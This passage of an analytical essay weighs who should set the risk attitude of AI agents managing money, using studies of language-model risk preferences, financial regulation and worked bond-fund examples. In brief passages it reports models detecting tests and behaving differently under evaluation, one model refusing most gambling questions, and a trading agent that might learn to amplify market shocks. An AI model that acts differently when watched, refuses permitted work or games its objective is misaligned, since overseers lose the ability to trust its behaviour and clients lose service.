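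Ouyang and colleagues gave each of the five models an ethics score, the share of conduct questions it answered correctly. Across all five, they estimated that a 10% rise in this score cut risk-taking by 2% to 8%, depending on the test. They ran each test 500 times per model, but the estimate still rests on only five models. GPT-4o already scored above 90% on every principle, and neither its score nor its risk-taking changed much. Mistral's scores roughly doubled, and it had one of the largest drops in risk-taking. The estimate therefore depends heavily on Mistral, a model that few firms would use to manage a bond fund.

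Tuning could also have changed Mistral in ways other than teaching it good conduct. Its score on an intelligence test barely changed, but its score on a sentiment test fell from 70% to 17%, and a more pessimistic model might avoid bets because it predicts losses. Tuning another copy on the same number of neutral conversations would help separate the effect of the principles from that of tuning itself. Among models that had not been retuned, a model's place in a public safety ranking explained only about 9% of the variation in its risk ranking.

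The researchers then gave the Mistral versions transcripts of earnings calls that managers of large US firms held with investors between 2015 and 2019. Each version rated how the firm planned to change its capital spending, passage by passage, from −1 for a substantial cut to 1 for a substantial increase. The untuned version's ratings averaged 0.124 and the fully tuned version's averaged 0.001. Moderate tuning could help, since ratings from the version tuned only for honesty tracked later spending more closely than the untuned version's. The fully tuned version's ratings had no statistically significant link with later spending.

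Ouyang and colleagues conclude that heavily tuned models could lead firms to invest too little. But a firm's spending plan is a fact, and a risk-averse analyst can report it as accurately as a bold one. The scoring also gave zero to the answer "no information is provided", so a model that gave that answer more often would look pessimistic. In a further test on 500 transcripts, scores fell close to zero for the tuned versions of all five models, including GPT-4o, whose ethics score had hardly moved, so better conduct is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

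### An attitude or a guess about the user

Mikaelson and colleagues doubt that questions about money reveal a model's own attitude to risk. Training data contains many experiments in which people chose between gambles, so a model may reproduce their choices. It may also predict what its user would want. Money also means something different to a model, which doesn't pay bills and usually can't buy anything for itself. They add that models' answers to hypothetical questions often don't match what they do as agents, and that some models can detect when they are being tested.

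Their own experiments support the idea of a guess, at least for some models. They offered nine models an even-odds gamble worth 10 play tokens on average and looked for the certain amount each would accept instead. Claude Opus 5 valued the gamble at 9.10 tokens when the tokens were for itself and at 7.98 when they were for a person. Kimi K3's valuation fell from 9.60 to 7.76. Four others, including GPT-5.6 Sol, made no meaningful distinction between the two cases. In its explanations, Llama 4 Maverick treated the decision-maker's risk preference as unspecified and filled in a default, which changed with the size of the stakes.

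Training can raise or lower a model's general risk aversion. It can also improve the model's estimate of what an unknown client would want, but a single sentence from that client may improve it more. The more a model's caution depends on the assumed owner of the money, the less the developer can claim to be setting a risk attitude, and the more the developer is supplying missing information that someone else could provide.

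The results also give some reason to doubt the claim that alignment makes models cautious. GPT-4.1 valued an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at 7.57. GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which is close enough to the expected value of 10 to count as risk-neutral because the test moved in whole tokens. If alignment always increased caution, successive models should have become more cautious, but OpenAI's mostly became less so. Much else changed between generations, so this doesn't refute the experiment on Mistral, but it does make that experiment a poor basis for predicting how current models behave.

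Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models increasingly calculate the average outcome of each option and pick the option with the highest. Older models made the same calculation but more often let the details of the situation override it. Among the replies that chose the higher average, the share that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Such a model is predictable, but it may overlook a legal duty that should have changed its answer.

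Finance was a partial exception. The researchers described a teachers' pension fund choosing between a certain return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year for a decade. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both close to risk-neutral elsewhere, became strongly risk-averse. So did Opus 5, which cited a fund manager's duty and the fact that savers had not agreed to the gamble. The researchers point out that a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice. Still, a learned rule about pension money would explain the results better than a general preference for certainty.

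The models also became more cautious as the sums grew. As the average value of an even-odds gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the discount that Claude Sonnet 5 applied for risk rose from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from zero to about 8%. This is compatible with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that rankings of models stayed fairly steady at different stakes, because every model can become more cautious without the ranking changing. An agent that a firm tests with $1,000 may therefore be more cautious when it manages the firm's fund.

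A 24% discount on these gambles corresponds to a g of only about 1.9, and at that level the bond-fund agent holds. That inference is shaky because the experiments used only even odds, while the bond fund faces a one-in-five chance of a large loss. The word "pension" in the mandate might affect the agent's decision more than the odds do.

### How far instructions move the default

A model's default risk attitude would matter much less if a sentence in the mandate could reliably replace it. *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied how far risk aversion in language models can be manipulated. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite partly matched human behaviour, but notable differences remained. A model whose risk aversion shifts less than people's does would make cautious and bold clients look more alike than they are.

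Instructions to be bold may change a model's risk-taking more than instructions to be careful. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 scored in the mid-to-high 20s on a risk-taking scale with a plain prompt. Cautious prompts lowered the scores only to the low 20s, while aggressive prompts raised them to between 30 and 45. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also responded, but less predictably.

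A model's risk-taking may change in jumps as its instructions change. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) used seven graded instructions, from an absolute preference for certainty to an absolute preference for risk. A client who picked the third level would expect different results from the fourth. But *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) found that GPT-5.5's choices between a safer and a riskier investment changed abruptly as instructions to be risk-averse grew stronger, so neighbouring levels could produce the same trade. Portfolio shares may respond more smoothly, as they did on average when Bakshi and colleagues varied a household's risk rating. Jumps matter most in either-or choices, such as whether to sell the whole bond fund or hold it.

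Liu, Tang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found that models made reasonable choices for a described person in simple settings but did worse in complex ones. In the poker-style games of *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), most models played less when entering a hand cost more, but some pulled back broadly while others kept playing and raised less. Two agents that look equally cautious in a calm market might therefore behave differently in a sell-off.

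Ouyang and colleagues tested whether an instruction could undo their tuning. They told each Mistral version to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse before offering the $10 bet. The untuned version staked $8.16, $7.16 and $1.78 respectively. The version tuned on all three principles staked nothing under any instruction, and in the portfolio test it always put between 34% and 39% in the index fund. The researchers conclude that alignment makes models cautious in a way that prompts can't easily override. Yet the version tuned only for harmlessness staked $9.00, $4.39 and $0.10, a wider range than the untuned one, so Mistral became unresponsive because of the heavier tuning rather than alignment as such.

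### The case for the developer

A client can override a model's default risk attitude if it responds to instructions. If it doesn't, the developer has in effect chosen for every client, and correcting the default requires retraining the model, which the developer can do. The developer also controls when one version replaces another. Ouyang and colleagues warn that an unannounced update could leave a firm with a strategy built around a risk attitude its model no longer has. The developer could catch such a change by testing each version before release. Otherwise, thousands of firms might each discover it after trading.

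Many users will also not specify a risk preference. Someone who gives an assistant their savings and tells it to grow them has left g to the model. A risk-neutral model would bet all the savings on the favourable version of the $10 bet and lose them two times in three. The bet makes money on average, but few people would accept it if they understood it. A moderately cautious default would protect these users without requiring them to know what a risk preference is.

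Developers could add hard bounds against actions that almost no client would want, such as borrowing in a client's name without asking. Building a bound into the model once should cost less than building it into every product. The bound would also cover people who have no firm supporting them, like the hydrologist in Calgary.

### Losses, reach and side effects

Outsiders can also measure a model's default risk attitude. University researchers and Rethink Priorities, the research organisation where Mikaelson and colleagues work, measured these models from outside, and Ouyang and colleagues retuned GPT-4o through a commercial service. But outsiders lack advance notice of new versions and control over whether old ones stay available. That supports a duty on developers to test and disclose changes more than it supports a right to choose how cautious everyone's agent should be.

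A cautious default also lowers returns for some of the people it is meant to protect. On the test's figures, Mistral's portfolio before tuning, with 58% in shares, has an average return of about 7.1% a year, compared with about 5.9% after tuning, with 35% in shares. If those averages held for 30 years, an investment of 100 would grow on average to roughly 780 in the first portfolio and 560 in the second. The second may suit a pensioner who needs the money soon, but a thirty-year-old who never asked for that much safety would, on average, end up with less.

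The developer doesn't bear that loss. Its customers are more likely to notice a crash in their savings than a return they never earned, so the developer has a reason to make models too cautious. Competition could push the other way if users prefer whichever model earned more last year. Neither pressure depends on what the bond fund's owners can afford to lose. If regulators hold the bond fund's firm primarily responsible, as many in the Cambridge survey would, the firm will have to answer for a risk attitude it did not choose.

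A developer's mistakes also have wider effects than a fund manager's. Because so many financial firms build on external models, one change in training can make many funds more or less cautious at once, affecting the market as well as the funds' owners. A firm that misjudges its own clients' appetite for risk does less damage, and a client who dislikes the result can move to a firm that judged differently, though moving doesn't help if both firms run the same model.

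The Mistral experiment suggests that a developer could change a model's risk attitude by accident. Tuning a model to be more honest or to refuse dangerous requests might also make it buy fewer shares. This is a good reason to have developers test for financial side effects, but it does little to support giving them the final say, because an accidental side effect is not a judgement about how much risk a saver should take.

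Hard bounds are also less firm when they are trained into a model than the term suggests. Mikaelson and colleagues had to leave Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions, including 69% of the gambles on a person's behalf. On a question about an AI system's own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the safe option came first. A limit in the software that places orders does not depend on wording. That software also has access to the size of a position, while a model asked to approve a $10,000 bet may not have been told whether the money is a client's entire savings or 1% of them.

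A refusal isn't always the cautious outcome either. If a filter meant to prevent harm makes the model behind the bond fund decline to answer during the sell-off, the fund keeps its bonds, which is the riskier option, and the owners still face a 20% chance of losing 15.

A developer could state its intended default in a model specification, a document that describes how its models should behave. A useful clause would specify how much average return the model gives up for safety when it has no instructions about risk, how that amount changes with the sums involved, and which instructions override the default. Outsiders could then test each version of the model against the clause. A clause such as "Be careful with money" would leave g as open as a vague mandate does.

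Mikaelson and colleagues found that models' choices barely changed with the phrasing of the prompt when it stated a definite consequence, such as the seizure of a bank whose result fell below a threshold. When the prompt left the model to judge how much a bad result mattered, rewording it changed their choices several times as much. Clients and firms are the ones who know such consequences, for example that a loss of 10 would force the bond fund to close.

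The specification could also tell the model to ask for a loss limit before its first trade and to do nothing until it has one. This would protect a new account holder who had only cash and had set no limit. In the bond fund's case, the rule would still favour one side, because the agent would keep holding the bonds while it waited for an answer.

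## The client's claim and the firm's claim

Clients and firms both know more than a model's developer about the effects of a loss, but they have different grounds for claiming the right to decide how much risk the agent takes. The client owns the money, while the firm runs the agent and answers to regulators for the agent's actions.

### The argument for the client

The client's case has three premises:

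1. The money belongs to the client, who takes the gains and losses.
2. Reasonable people differ in how much average return they would give up for safety.
3. Someone who acts for another person should follow that person's attitude to risk.

If all three are true, the agent should sell the bonds when the owner's risk aversion, g, is above about 4.5 and hold them when it is lower.

The first premise is true of the bond fund, whose owners bear the whole loss of 15 if prices fall further. It holds less well for anyone who invests borrowed money, because the lender bears part of any large enough loss.

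Experiments support the second premise, at least as a description of people. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, by Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, cites a study by the economists Holt and Laury in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, 13% to 29% risk-neutral and 6% to 15% risk-seeking, depending on the condition. Some of these people might be mistaken, since some decision theorists think a rational person considers only expected utility. But even on this theory, two sensible owners can want opposite trades, because a loss of 15 does more harm to a pensioner than to a millionaire.

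The third premise is the most disputed. Clatterbuck and colleagues borrow three positions on it from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. On the deferential view, whoever acts for a client should adopt the client's attitude to risk as far as possible. On the permissive view, they may use any reasonable attitude, including their own. On the required view, an outside standard fixes one correct attitude, whatever either party prefers. Human professions don't settle the matter, because a lawyer speaks for the client but a doctor needn't order every test that an anxious patient wants.

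Suppose a financial adviser makes a reckless bet with a cautious client's retirement savings, and the bet pays off. If an attitude to risk is only a strategy for getting money, the client has lost nothing. If people also care about what risks others take with their money, the client has lost something despite the profit. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the first view supports the permissive or required position and the second supports deference.

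However, the client may not need to win that argument. An attitude to risk guides choices made before anyone knows the result, so a lucky result cannot show that the choice was acceptable. The cautious client would have refused the bet if asked beforehand, and an adviser who relies on being forgiven afterwards has risked the client's money without consent.

### A proxy or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design an agent around these views. A Proxy Agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk, so the user controls it by making sure it has learned that attitude correctly. With an Off-the-Shelf Tool, experts fix or tightly limit the attitude to risk in advance, and the user chooses from a menu and can judge each option by its record.

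A proxy suits people who want decisions made as they would make them. It is also the natural design for an agent that others will assume speaks for its user, such as one negotiating a loan. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had something similar in mind when it launched a review of AI in retail finance. Insurance Age's *FCA launches AI review with Sheldon Mills at the helm* reports that the regulator expected richer data might let agents go beyond doing things for a consumer and "act as me".

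A tool suits people who want a good result and don't mind how an expert gets it. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of three model portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014.

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Average yearly return | Largest loss | What $10,000 became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | 8.1% | 14.0% | $389,519 |
| Moderate | 60% | 9.4% | 32.3% | $676,126 |
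| Aggressive | 80% | 10.0% | 44.4% | $892,028 |

A saver who has never heard of g can see from this table what more safety would have cost. But none of the options suits someone who can't afford to lose more than 10%, and the figures come from one period, so future results may differ.

Clatterbuck and colleagues favour the tool over a faithful copy of the user's risk attitudes. They think the available data on those attitudes is too coarse to make such a copy, and that some users would ask for reckless agents. They also point out that we don't usually expect human agents to match their clients' attitudes exactly. As a starting point, they propose having users rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and sorting the answers into five classes. An agent could then adjust within its class as it learns about the user, but it wouldn't apply what it learns from decisions about flights to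 decisions about pensions.

Their practical argument depends on how well preferences can be measured now, so better methods could weaken it. The bond fund needs a tool rather than a proxy for a more lasting reason. Its agent makes one decision for all the owners, so it cannot copy each owner's attitude to risk. The fund can at most publish its own attitude and let people choose whether to buy. An agent that manages one person's savings could be a proxy, so the client has a stronger claim to set its preferences.

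Even a proxy may need guardrails, which limit the risk attitudes it will adopt. Clatterbuck and colleagues draw an analogy to a self-driving car, which shouldn't go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit just because its passenger likes speed. In finance, they ask whether a developer could responsibly offer an assistant so fond of risk that it puts everything into lottery tickets. They support limits but offer no general test for when an attitude becomes unreasonable, saying it depends on the stakes and the setting.

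Without such a test, whoever sets the guardrails may impose their own taste. One safeguard is to distinguish refusing to help a client from preventing the client from acting. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into crypto but doesn't have to help. The client can then find another adviser. But if most agents run on a few models with the same limits, a refusal could amount to a ban.

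### What the law already asks

Investment law gives the client's attitude to risk a formal role. The EU's MiFID II law requires firms that give investment advice or manage a client's portfolio to ensure that their choices suit the client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. The UK has similar suitability rules, and its Consumer Duty also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In the US, Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in retail customers' best interest when making recommendations to them, and investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty.

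None of these rules requires the firm to be a perfect proxy for the client. A firm may choose among many suitable investments, and a client's appetite for risk doesn't make an investment suitable if the client couldn't withstand the loss. This resembles deference to the client within a limit. That limit is easier to defend than a general ban on risky investments because it depends on the client's finances rather than somebody else's taste.

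Supervisors have said that these duties don't change when AI gives the advice. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2024) told firms using AI to serve retail clients that they must still act in the client's best interest. According to CMS's *ESMA issues first formal guidance on use of AI in retail financial*, ESMA wanted a "heightened level of diligence" for advice and portfolio management, because firms must ensure that these services are suitable for each client.

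The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokers, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). One risk it listed was an agent acting beyond what its user intended, according to BLG's *FINRA's 2026 Report Addresses Emerging Trends And Current Practices Relating To Generative* (2026). The following month, FINRA said in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post about agents, that it was creating no new requirements and that its existing rules applied to any technology.

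People already break these rules without AI. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports that FINRA found some firms had allowed concentrations in annuities, a kind of retirement contract, that didn't match the customer's risk profile and time horizon. An agent could repeat this error on a larger scale if its objective doesn't account for the customer. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* warns that systems optimised for speed or performance may take steps that conflict with duties to particular customers. It adds that supervisors will therefore need to examine how firms design those objectives.

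The client's legal protection has two large gaps. Suitability rules apply when a firm recommends the bond fund to someone or manages that person's portfolio, but they don't require the fund's agent to look up each owner's risk tolerance during a sell-off. The second gap is advice from general-purpose chatbots. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), the FCA's review published in July, reported that around 26% of UK consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, though few realise that the formal routes to compensation won't apply. The FCA will examine the boundary of its regulation within three to six months of the review's publication, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

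These duties also make it hard for a firm to put the market first. If selling the bonds would cost the fund's owners less on average, a firm that held them to help other bondholders would struggle to explain how that served its clients.

### Unstable preferences, panic and harm to others

Clients don't have fixed attitudes to risk that an agent can simply read. In the US household survey, 41% changed their answer about financial risk within two years. A client filling in a questionnaire on a calm day may also sound bolder than they will be when their money is at risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that Holt and Laury's participants avoided risk more when they played for real money than when the gambles were hypothetical, especially at high stakes.

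An unstable answer is a reason to measure again, but it doesn't give anyone else a better claim to the money. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that, after a bad result, an agent could tell its user that the result had a 20% chance and ask whether to keep making such decisions. The agent would learn more this way than by asking the user to rate the outcome, because the question reminds the user that a good decision can end badly. But a client who has just lost 15 may not be in a state to answer it well.

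Panic is a harder objection because the client has given two sincere instructions. In January they told the agent to hold through any crash, but now that one has come, they want to sell everything. Selling may lock in a loss the client will regret, but refusing to sell overrules the owner of the money.

The new instruction may reflect a change in the client's circumstances rather than panic. Suppose the client has a g of 10 and another 900 in the bank. The agent should then hold the bonds, because selling makes sense only when g is above about 48. If the client's business fails and the 900 is gone, the threshold drops to about 4.5 and the agent should sell, even though the client's attitude to risk hasn't changed. Dismissing the instruction as fear would be a serious mistake, so the agent should ask what has changed in the client's life before it asks about their mood.

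Clients can also plan for their own panic, for example by letting the agent sell up to a third of the fund immediately but requiring a day's delay for anything more. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review calls for consumers to be able to give agents authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable. A delay is compatible with that because the client can still withdraw the authority, though not within the worst hour. But if prices collapse during that day, the client loses up to 15 on bonds that could have been sold for a loss of 4. The client should see that possible loss before agreeing to the delay.

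Following every short-term preference can also frustrate a longer-term one. Take a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss, although it gains $125 on average. Over 100 tosses, the average gain is $12,500 and the chance of losing money overall is about 7%. An agent that asks for approval of each toss may get 100 refusals from a client who would have accepted the whole series. Thoma argues more generally that the right amount of caution depends on the level at which someone makes the decision. However, the example assumes the tosses are independent, and investments often fall together in a crisis.

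The last objection is that owning money gives the client no right to impose losses on others, which even sensible clients can do when their actions are combined. Mills estimates that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts in the UK. Agents that kept moving each customer's savings to the best rate would help those customers, but he warns that these constant transfers could change pricing and products in the savings market. Banks also lend on the assumption that most deposits will stay where they are.

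This objection supports limiting what the client may decide, but not giving the decision to someone else. A rule could cap how fast an agent may move money, or charge for the harm that a sale causes, and still let each client choose how much risk to take within it, just as a speed limit leaves drivers to choose where they go.

### The case for the firm

When a bank trades with its own capital, it can make the same argument as the client. Its shareholders own the capital and take the first losses, and the agent acts for them.

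The firm also knows about positions that an agent on one trading desk may not see. Suppose a bank owns the bonds in the example, and another desk has already paid for a contract that pays 12 if the bonds fall further. If the bank holds the bonds, it can lose at most 3. If it sells them, it loses 4 whenever prices recover. A cautious agent that sees only the bonds would sell and make the bank's results more variable, while the firm's risk managers would tell it to hold.

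Most large financial firms also have a risk appetite statement, a board-approved document that sets out how much and what kinds of risk the firm will accept. Committees turn it into limits for each business, and engineers turn those limits into code. The bond fund's ban on taking more than a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 or more could come from such a statement. This process leaves a record of who chose the limit and when, unlike a model's default or a client's vague instruction.

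The code may still fail to do what the board intended. An agent that estimates the chance of the bad case at 9% instead of 20% may hold the bonds without breaking the 10% limit. A board that approves the limit without asking who estimates the probability has only partly set the firm's attitude to risk.

Regulators already expect people at the firm to answer for these choices. In its AI guidance, ESMA said that "firms' decisions remain the responsibility of management bodies", whether people or software make them (quoted in FStech's *EU Watchdog Warns Banks That AI Doesn't Absolve Boardroom Duty*). The UK's Senior Managers Regime goes further by making named individuals responsible for parts of a firm and for taking reasonable steps to prevent failures. Mills found that no firm wanted to change this model of accountability.

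Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee proposed a demanding version of the same principle in a speech covered in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep*. Speaking for himself, he said that a manager who uses a highly complex trading system has chosen it over a simpler one, and is responsible if the difference between them causes a problem. If a neural network lost money by holding bonds that a simple rule would have sold, then under Hall's principle the manager couldn't defend the loss by saying that nobody understood the network.

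Greater autonomy will make such responsibility harder to apply. Mills describes five roles for people who work with AI, from an operator who uses it as a tool to an observer who sets boundaries and monitors the results. With the bond-fund agent, the manager is an observer. The manager sees the sale only after the agent has made it, so the only human decisions to judge are the earlier ones about limits, tests and monitoring. Mills agrees that the Senior Managers Regime still applies, but says that firms and regulators must work out how.

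A person who will take the blame needs real control. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn developers against avoiding liability by asking users to approve an agent's plans at the last second. They discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, yet only the test driver faced criminal charges. A fund manager who gets ten seconds to approve a sale, or a client who gets a phone notification during a market crash, is in a similar position.

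Because the firm is accountable for an agent, it has a strong claim to set limits on the agent and to stop it. That accountability doesn't by itself justify applying the firm's own taste for risk to a client's savings. Similarly, a builder is responsible for the safety of a house, but the owner decides whether to spend money on a larger one.

### Who loses when a bank gambles

The firm's claim to set its own risk preference is weakest when other people bear part of its losses. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, all in the bonds from the example. It owes 95 to depositors and other creditors, so its shareholders' equity is 5. If the agent sells, the bank has 96 and repays its creditors in full, which leaves the shareholders with 1, a loss of 4.

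If the agent holds, there is an 80% chance that the bonds recover and the shareholders keep their 5. There is a 20% chance that the assets fall to 85. The shareholders then lose their 5, and the creditors, who are owed 95, lose 10. Limited liability means the shareholders don't have to make up the difference.

| Choice | Shareholders' average loss | Creditors' average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
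| Sell | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Hold | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 3 |

Shareholders therefore prefer to hold by a wide margin. In this case the gamble loses less in total than selling, so it isn't wasteful. But creditors should worry that they take on an average loss of 2, with no share of the recovery, so that shareholders can save 3.

If p is the chance of the bad case, holding loses 15p on average, of which the shareholders bear only 5p. Selling loses 4, so holding loses more in total once p passes the risk-neutral threshold of about 27%. The shareholders, however, still prefer to hold until p reaches 80%, where 5p equals 4. At even odds, holding would lose 7.5 on average, but the shareholders would still prefer it to selling because their share of that loss is 2.5.

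An agent rewarded for raising shareholder value could have exactly this preference. Its score would stop falling once the equity was gone, so it would hold at even odds. It would sell if its designer scored it on the value of the bank's assets instead. Human managers have the same incentive to hold, but some would hesitate because they fear disgrace or care about depositors. The agent would hesitate only if its objective included those concerns.

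### Capital rules, deferred pay and supervision

The best-known remedy is to require banks to have more equity. If equity E is between 4 and 15, the shareholders lose E in the bad case, so they prefer to hold only when p is below 4/E.

| Equity | Creditors' average loss from holding, when p = 20% | Shareholders prefer to sell when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 80% |
| 8 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 40% |
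| 15 | 0 | 27% |

With equity of 15, the shareholders bear the whole loss and want to sell at the same point as a risk-neutral bond fund. At the original odds of 20%, more equity doesn't change their decision to hold, but it moves the cost from the creditors to them.

Capital rules can backfire when a bank is already weak. Suppose regulators require equity of at least 3% of assets. If the bank sells its bonds, it has equity of 1 against assets of 96, or about 1%, and breaks the rule. If accounting rules let it record the unsold bonds at 100, it still appears to have 5%. The capital rule then gives the agent another reason to hold the bonds. The rule works as intended only if the bank must recognise the fall in value whether or not it sells.

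Deferred pay changes the incentives of the people who choose the agent's objective. Banks in the UK and EU must hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for several years and can cut the deferred part if losses emerge. Suppose a manager will earn a bonus of 1 if the bonds recover and nothing if the agent sells, and has D in deferred pay that disappears if the bank fails. Selling leaves the manager with D. Holding has an 80% chance of leaving the manager with D + 1 and otherwise leaves nothing, so it is worth 0.8 × (D + 1) on average. At these odds, the manager gains from selling only if the deferred pay is worth more than four times the bonus. A smaller deferral could comply with the rules and still leave the manager better off, on average, if the agent holds.

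Supervisors could test how bad the odds must be before the agent sells, which they can't easily learn from a human trader. They could run a copy of the agent through the same sell-off many times, raising p from 20% to 90%, and see when it decides to sell. If it sells at 27%, it counts the bank's whole loss, and if it waits until 80%, it is acting for the shareholders alone. A cautious bank would sell below 27%. The test could mislead if the agent behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, so supervisors would also need to compare the results with its real trades.

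These remedies make the firm's claim more credible, but each depends on someone outside the firm. A bank has a good case for choosing its own risks if it has enough equity to absorb its losses. Equity of 5 is too little, and the board's approval does not mean that the creditors have consented.

### One agent and many clients

When a firm manages other people's money, its interests can instead make it too cautious. Suppose the firm earns a yearly fee of 1% of the bond fund, and a loss of more than 10 would force the fund to close. If the agent sells, next year's fee is 0.96. If it holds, the fee is 1 with an 80% chance and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.8. The firm therefore expects to earn more by selling, even if all the fund's owners are risk-neutral and would rather hold. The same company could have one agent that gambles for its shareholders and another that is too cautious with its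 clients' money.

Clients also conflict with one another when many want to leave at once. Suppose 100 owners each have 1 in the bond fund, which pays anyone who leaves the last published value of 1. The fund still loses 4% on the bonds it sells to raise the cash. If 50 owners leave, it must sell bonds worth about 52, which leaves about 0.96 for each owner who stays. If 90 leave, the remaining ten get 0.625 each, and if 96 leave, the last four get nothing.

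Under that rule, an agent that faithfully represented a single owner would try to get out first. A hundred such agents would start a run even if every owner had been willing to accept the original risk. The firm can remove this incentive by paying owners who leave 0.96, so that they cover the cost of selling. Each owner then faces the original choice between a certain 0.96 and a gamble on the bonds, and can decide by their own g.

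Separate accounts don't avoid the problem if one agent manages them all. Suppose 100 clients each own one unit of the same bond, and the price falls steadily from 1 to 0.92 as the agent sells. If it sells for one client at a time, the first gets almost 1 and the last gets 0.92, so it can't put every client first. It could pool the sales and give everyone the average price, 0.96, which is fairer, but it still has to decide whose bonds to include.

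The clients' risk preferences don't settle that question, because what each client wants depends on what the agent does for the others. If the agent sells for only half of them, those clients get an average of 0.98. Holding is worth 0.97 on average, so even a risk-neutral client would want the agent to sell for them. If the agent sells for all of them, they get 0.96, and a risk-neutral client would rather have held.

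Only someone who acts for all the clients can make that rule, so the firm has a better claim here than any single client. But the firm also has its own interests. It wants to keep its fees, and if it owns some of the same bonds, every sale for a client lowers the value of its own holding. It should therefore fix the order of sales and how it will share the costs before a crisis, and tell clients the rule when they sign up. Clients who dislike the rule can then choose another firm, but outside investors who own the same bonds don't have that choice, even though the price falls for them too.

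## The public authority's claim in a crisis

Investors outside a fund have no contract that lets them object when the fund's agent sells. If their own agents sell too, the fund also loses. Among the candidates, only a public authority, such as a central bank or a market regulator, can make one rule for every fund, and this is the starting point for its claim to set objectives in a crisis.

### A hundred funds with the same bonds

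Suppose a hundred funds, each worth 100, own the bonds in the example, and each fund's agent either sells everything or holds everything. If the other funds all hold, the original figures apply: selling costs 4, and holding carries a 20% chance of losing 15. If the others all sell, selling costs 12 because buyers pay less. The chance of losing 15 by holding rises to 90%, because falling prices force indebted investors to sell and the companies that issued the bonds struggle to borrow. Assume that the cost of selling and the chance of loss both rise linearly between these extremes as more of the other funds sell. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

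| Share of other funds that sell | Value if this fund sells | Chance of the bad case | Average value of holding | Worth of holding to an owner with g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 20% | 97.0 | 95.9 |
| 40% | 92.8 | 48% | 92.8 | 91.3 |
| All | 88.0 | 90% | 86.5 | 86.0 |

If the owners have a risk aversion, g, of 5, selling beats holding in every row. Each agent therefore sells without needing to predict what the others will do, and every fund ends with 88. If they had all held, each fund would have had a gamble that its owners value at 95.9. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent serves its clients faithfully and yet all the clients end up worse off by almost 8.

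With risk-neutral owners, the funds can end up either holding or selling. Their agents hold if they expect the others to hold, which gives an average of 97, and sell if they expect more than 40% of the others to sell. A rumour could be enough to make them sell, and so could a cautious minority. If 41 of the hundred funds have owners with a g of 5, their sales exceed the 40% threshold and lead the other 59 to sell too.

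Nearly all these owners would choose the outcome in which everyone holds. The value of that outcome falls as g rises, but it stays above 88 until g reaches about 47. Disagreements about risk make it hard for one agent to serve many clients, but they matter much less here.

Economists call a cost that a decision imposes on outsiders an externality. When all the other funds are selling, one more sale lowers the price for each of them by about 0.08, or 8 in total. The owner of the fund making that sale gains about 2 compared with holding, if the owner's g is 5. No client's risk preference includes the loss of 8 to the other funds, so improving the client questionnaire would not reveal it. Someone who owned all hundred funds would hold, because that loss would be their own.

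The funds could promise each other to hold, but each would do slightly better by breaking the promise, and competition law restricts what rivals may agree about their trading. This is the case for an outside rule, but the rule need not change what the agents pursue. A charge of 2 on every sale would make even the owners with a g of 5 prefer to hold, so nobody would sell or pay the charge. A central bank could also stop the price from falling by offering to buy the bonds at 96.

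Something like the example happens among human traders. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), hedge funds using borrowed money follow similar strategies in many countries' government bond markets. Market intelligence suggested that their efforts to cut borrowing had contributed to a fall in French government bond prices. Other markets suffered little, so this was a mild case. The Bank warned that in a severe stress such selling could stop a market from working properly and hurt the banks that lend to the funds.

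### What officials have asked for

In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall imagined two trading agents. "Val" works out what an asset is worth and buys when it is cheap, while "Flo" tries to predict what other traders will do. If a panic pushed the price of some bonds down to 90 while they were still worth 97 on average, Val would buy. Flo would sell if it predicted more selling, pushing the price further below their value. Hall worried more that Flo might discover that it earns most in turmoil and learn to make shocks worse, which nobody would notice on ordinary days.

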